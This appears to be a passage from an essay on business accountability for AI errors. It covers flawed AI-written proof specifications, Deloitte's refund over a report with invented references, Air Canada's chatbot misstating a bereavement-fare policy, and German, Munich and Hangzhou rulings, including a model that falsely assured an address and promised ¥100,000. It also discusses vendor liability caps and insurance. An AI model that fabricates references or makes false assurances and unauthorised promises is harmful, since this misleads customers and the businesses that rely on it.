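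A larger problem for business software is that a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. A proof that it never crashes wouldn't catch a report that lists the wrong warranty date. Such errors are logic bugs. They break the unwritten rules of how software should work and rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Somebody has to write those rules down before a proof can rule out logic bugs.

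Suppose Ostler sells a year of pump maintenance for $12,000 and should record $1,000 of revenue each month. An agent proves that the monthly amounts always add up to the contract price. The proof is valid, but a program that recorded all $12,000 in January would also meet that condition. The proof needed to show that each month gets an equal share.

AI often writes statements that are wrong in this way. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several examples. One AI system translated a false arithmetic claim that began by supposing that 3 to the power of x equals 5. It restricted x to whole numbers, none of which fit, and since anything follows from an impossible supposition, the false claim became provable. In another study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into statements for a proof checker. The checker accepted 89.5% of them as properly written, but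 only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

Correlated errors can recur at this stage. If Ostler's agent misreads a maintenance contract when it writes the code, it may well misread it the same way when it writes the statement to prove. In a study of specifications for computer code, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have reason to stress how much expertise the job takes, but the figures come from other researchers. Ostler's accountants would need to write the statement themselves, or at least work through a few contracts by hand to check that the statement gives the right amounts.

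## Paying for mistakes: Deloitte's refund and Air Canada's chatbot

When a mistake gets past every check, someone has to pay for it, and the buyer of the work can sometimes make the vendor pay a share. Deloitte Australia gave the government a partial refund in 2025 for a report with invented references. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger, and the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people, but lost the case.

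### A report with invented references

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations uses a computer system to penalise people who do not meet the conditions of their welfare payments. In December 2024 the department hired Deloitte to check whether the system worked as intended. The contract was worth A$440,000, according to Tadros and Karp's *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025). Deloitte's final report was dated July 4, 2025, and the department published it that month.

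Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references in the report to works that did not exist. The report attributed two of them to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, which may have helped him spot them. He contacted the Australian Financial Review, which put his concerns to the department and Deloitte on August 22. Five days later, the newspaper asked about a quotation from a Federal Court judge. Deloitte had misspelled the judge's name and cited two paragraphs that the court's order did not contain.

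The department had looked at the footnotes before it accepted the report. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). After the newspaper asked questions, officials went through the references one by one and marked many as wrong, impossible to find or nonexistent. They could have done this in July, but they apparently trusted the expert's sources and checked only the layout.

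Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). The employment department had assessed and approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. Deloitte's staff had also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and format the citations, two tasks that looked clerical. The invented references came from the formatting. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output but missed some errors. Six weeks later its chief executive apologised and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

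In the corrected version, published in early October, Deloitte deleted more than a dozen false references and the invented quotation, and rewrote the reference list. It also disclosed that it had used the approved code-analysis tool. Its list of changes did not mention the formatting tools that had caused the errors.

Deloitte and the department said the findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge replied that nobody could trust them, because AI had done the core analysis. Neither the known errors nor the corrected footnotes show whether the code analysis was right. Only people with access to the government's code can repeat that analysis, whereas anyone can look up a cited book.

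### What the contract recovered

Deloitte was due the last instalment of its fee only if its final report met professional standards. In a letter released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), a senior official demanded that instalment back, A$97,587.11 including tax, and Deloitte repaid it. Without the condition on professional standards, the department would have had to show how much harm an invented footnote had done, and the legal fees could easily have exceeded the amount recovered.

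Deloitte refunded about 22% of the contract and kept roughly A$342,000. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) attacks the refund as too small. But Deloitte had more at stake than the refunded instalment, because its contracts with the department since 2021 were worth almost A$25 million.

The contract let the government reclaim an instalment, but it did not expose the error. Rudge was not a party to it and could read the report only because the government had published it. Even the finance department, which supervised the wider purchasing agreement, learned of the problem from the press. If Ostler had bought a similar report for its managers, the references might never have reached anyone who knew Crawford's work, and if its own agent had written the report, Ostler would have had no instalment to reclaim.

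### A fare that Air Canada did not offer

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within a week and later sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chat. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered a C$200 coupon instead of a refund.

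The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, treats this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

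Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Air Canada defended itself badly. It didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and it relied on a contract term without producing the contract. A company that could show careful testing might do better against a claim of negligence. The chat also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot's answer may have been a badly written scripted reply rather than something a language model made up. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless presents the case as one of an AI inventing a policy.

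As at Klarna, this public check depended on a customer willing to complain. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing C$880. If the chatbot had cost 1,000 passengers C$650 each and ten had gone to the tribunal, Air Canada would have repaid about C$6,500 of the C$650,000 the passengers lost.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a German appeal court reached a similar result in May 2026. A chatbot on a beauty clinic's website had falsely described the clinic's two managing directors as medical specialists. In the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court in Hamm rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot acted autonomously. After a complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter, so it had enough control to be responsible.

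The clinic also argued that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate text from the clinic's website, but the court rejected that argument too. It banned the false claims, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation and ordered the clinic to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court.

Later that month, a Munich court held that a search engine's AI summaries were the operator's own content, so the operator was directly liable when the summaries contained false statements about companies (LG München I, 2026).

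In January 2026, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a user's claim against the developer of a language model, and neither side appealed. The model's replies had included the wrong address for a university campus, an assurance that the address was right and a promise to pay ¥100,000 if it was not. The lawyer Ivy Liang explains that the court treated generative AI as a service, so the developer was liable only if it was at fault, and an error alone did not prove fault. The developer had not authorised the model to make promises on its behalf, according to Sixth Tone.

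These cases can be reconciled. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares, which a customer could reasonably expect the airline to know. The Chinese developer ran a general-purpose assistant and had no connection with the university. However, if Ostler's chatbot promised a customer a discount, a court that followed the Hangzhou ruling could still hold that Ostler never agreed to it. The customer would then have to prove that Ostler had been careless.

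DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar American decision by June. The law firm suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies liable for their chatbots' statements, whether or not the companies were careless. That would go further than the Canadian case, in which the tribunal found carelessness. A 2025 California law rules out part of Air Canada's defence. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though it can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable.

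### A loss of $1 million in three arrangements

These rulings concern harm to outsiders, who can usually bring a claim against the company they dealt with. A company that wants to recover its own loss from a supplier has to look at its contract with that supplier.

Even a company that still has a vendor may struggle to recover its loss. *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing* (Whale, 2026) warns that vendors may resist liability for errors once they start using AI. *AI agents* (Mottau and McNamara) adds that vendors often try to pass an AI supplier's terms on to their customers, which can weaken protections those customers have negotiated.

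The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 gave customers little protection against wrong answers. Neither company promised that its models' output would be correct. Both agreed to defend business customers, under certain conditions, against claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property. Both excluded liability for lost profits and limited most other liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

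Suppose a reviewer misses clause 14 in one of Ostler's contracts, and the supplier uses it to overcharge Ostler by $1 million. Ostler buys 1,000 reviews a year, and a vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees. Ostler can prove that the vendor was careless.

A vendor that uses human reviewers charges $500 a review, and the cap is $500,000. The vendor pays the first $50,000 and its insurer pays the rest. A vendor that uses agents charges $300 a review, so the cap falls to $300,000, and its insurer has excluded losses caused by AI. The model for Ostler's own agent costs $10 a review, or $10,000 a year.

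| Who bears the loss | Human vendor | Vendor using agents | Ostler's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostler | $500,000 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The vendor | $50,000 | $300,000 | No vendor |
| The vendor's insurer | $450,000 | $0 | No vendor |
| The model's supplier | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The model's supplier pays nothing because it never promised a correct review. Even if Ostler could prove a breach of some other promise, the cap would limit its recovery to $10,000, or 1% of the loss. In the middle column, Ostler could also bear the whole $1 million loss if the vendor had passed the AI supplier's disclaimer on to it.

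Caps based on fees therefore shrink as AI makes the work cheaper, even though clause 14 remains just as dangerous. A buyer can avoid this by negotiating a fixed cap, such as $1 million, instead of a multiple of the fees. The vendor would probably charge more for that, which would make the comparison with an in-house agent more accurate.

If we count only fees and running costs, the agent saved Ostler $200,000 a year compared with the human vendor. But in this example, Ostler bears an extra $500,000 when the agent misses the clause. One such loss every two and a half years would cancel the saving, even if the agent made no more mistakes than the vendor.

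If Ostler instead faced a $1 million claim that the agent had copied copyrighted text, OpenAI or Anthropic might have to defend Ostler and pay a settlement. That gives the model's supplier some reason to prevent copying, but the supplier owes Ostler nothing for a missed clause. Ostler bears that loss, so it has the strongest reason to check the agent's reviews, even if the head of legal who chose the agent does not.

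### What insurers exclude and what they test

Ostler could try to insure the loss instead. Older policies often don't mention AI, so the company and its insurer are left to argue over whether ordinary cover for professional errors includes an agent's mistakes. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drew up a broad exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. General liability policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and certain harms such as defamation, so they would rarely have paid for a missed clause even without the exclusions.

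Insurers have good reason to be cautious. A human reviewer who misreads a clause may harm one vendor's clients, but the same mistake by a widely used model could lead thousands of companies to claim in the same month. At $100,000 each, 10,000 claims would cost $1 billion, and insuring companies in many different industries would not reduce that risk.

Other insurers sell cover written for AI. Munich Re has offered performance guarantees for AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses caused by AI tools performing worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with a technical standard and tests to check that the agents meet it.

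An insurer's tests can serve as an outside check. Before covering Ostler's agent, the insurer might test the agent on 500 contracts with known problems and base the premium on how many it misses. It could also require Ostler to repeat the test whenever the model changes and to have a lawyer read every contract above a certain value. Like the insurers of Ostler's old vendor and of law firms, it has reason to be strict because it may have to pay for mistakes.

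But the insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. A policy might cover any decline in performance from an initial test in which the agent handled 95% of contracts correctly. If its accuracy later falls to 85%, it will mishandle 150 of Ostler's 1,000 contracts a year instead of 50. The insurer might pay for the extra 100 mistakes but not the expected 50. If the agent missed clause 14 while performing at its usual level, Ostler would still bear the loss. To claim on such a policy, Air Canada would have needed to show that its chatbot was doing worse than expected, not just that it had given Moffatt a wrong answer.

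An insurer's willingness to test also depends on the market, because a strict insurer can lose customers to one that asks fewer questions, at least until the claims arrive. Still, a company that cannot buy cover for its agent at a reasonable price has learned that insurers may consider the agent risky, something it would not have found in the agent's sales material.

### Defending an output as the company's own

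So a company may have to answer for work it did not do and could not easily have checked. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, build a theory of outsourcing on this problem. They distinguish the place where people give an AI system its tasks from the "accountability boundary", where somebody has to justify the result. AI agents make it easy to send a task to another firm, but responsibility for the result may stay with the firm that sent it.

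Whether it does depends on the cost of verifying an output and how far a company can transfer responsibility for it. If Ostler uses an outside tool to copy delivery dates out of contracts, somebody can check them against the originals, and the tool's supplier might guarantee the result. Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to buy such work as a separate component. Where verification is expensive or responsibility is hard to transfer, they expect one organisation to keep control of what they call accountability assets, such as the evidence, the review procedure and the power to sign off. A single service can also combine both arrangements.

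Air Canada fits the theory well, because the airline could not transfer responsibility for its fares to a chatbot. Neither could the clinic in Hamm transfer responsibility for its advertising to the firm that built its chatbot. Hydari and Muzaffar also warn of "rule debt", which builds up when companies let decision rules move out of their official systems and into agents' instructions, where nobody owns them, tests them or compares them with the official policy. Air Canada's chatbot was not an agent of that kind, but its 90-day rule contradicted the policy page it linked to, and the airline apparently noticed only when Moffatt complained.

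The Deloitte case fits the theory less well, because the theory explains who should keep control of the review better than it explains whether anyone will carry it out. Checking whether a book exists takes a few minutes, so the effort of verification does not explain why neither Deloitte nor the department did it. Deloitte had review procedures and the power to sign off, but owning those assets did not ensure that its staff used them properly.

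The department recovered A$97,587 from Deloitte, but its officials still had to explain the report to journalists, and the government had to answer for it in the Senate. A contract can shift part of the financial loss to a vendor, while the buyer remains answerable to the public.

Hydari and Muzaffar's advice may even work against an outside check, because they want whoever must defend the output to keep control of the evidence and the review. But the department hired Deloitte because an assurance about its own welfare system would be worth little if the department wrote it. Complete logs and a signature can help a company defend a bad decision as well as a good one, so someone outside the company still needs to be able to examine them.

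The theory rests on reasoning and illustrations, and nobody has yet tested its predictions on a large number of companies. But its practical point about evidence is sound. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, a death certificate and the dates of every application. Air Canada ran the chatbot and was best placed to explain the chatbot's answer, but it gave the tribunal almost no evidence.
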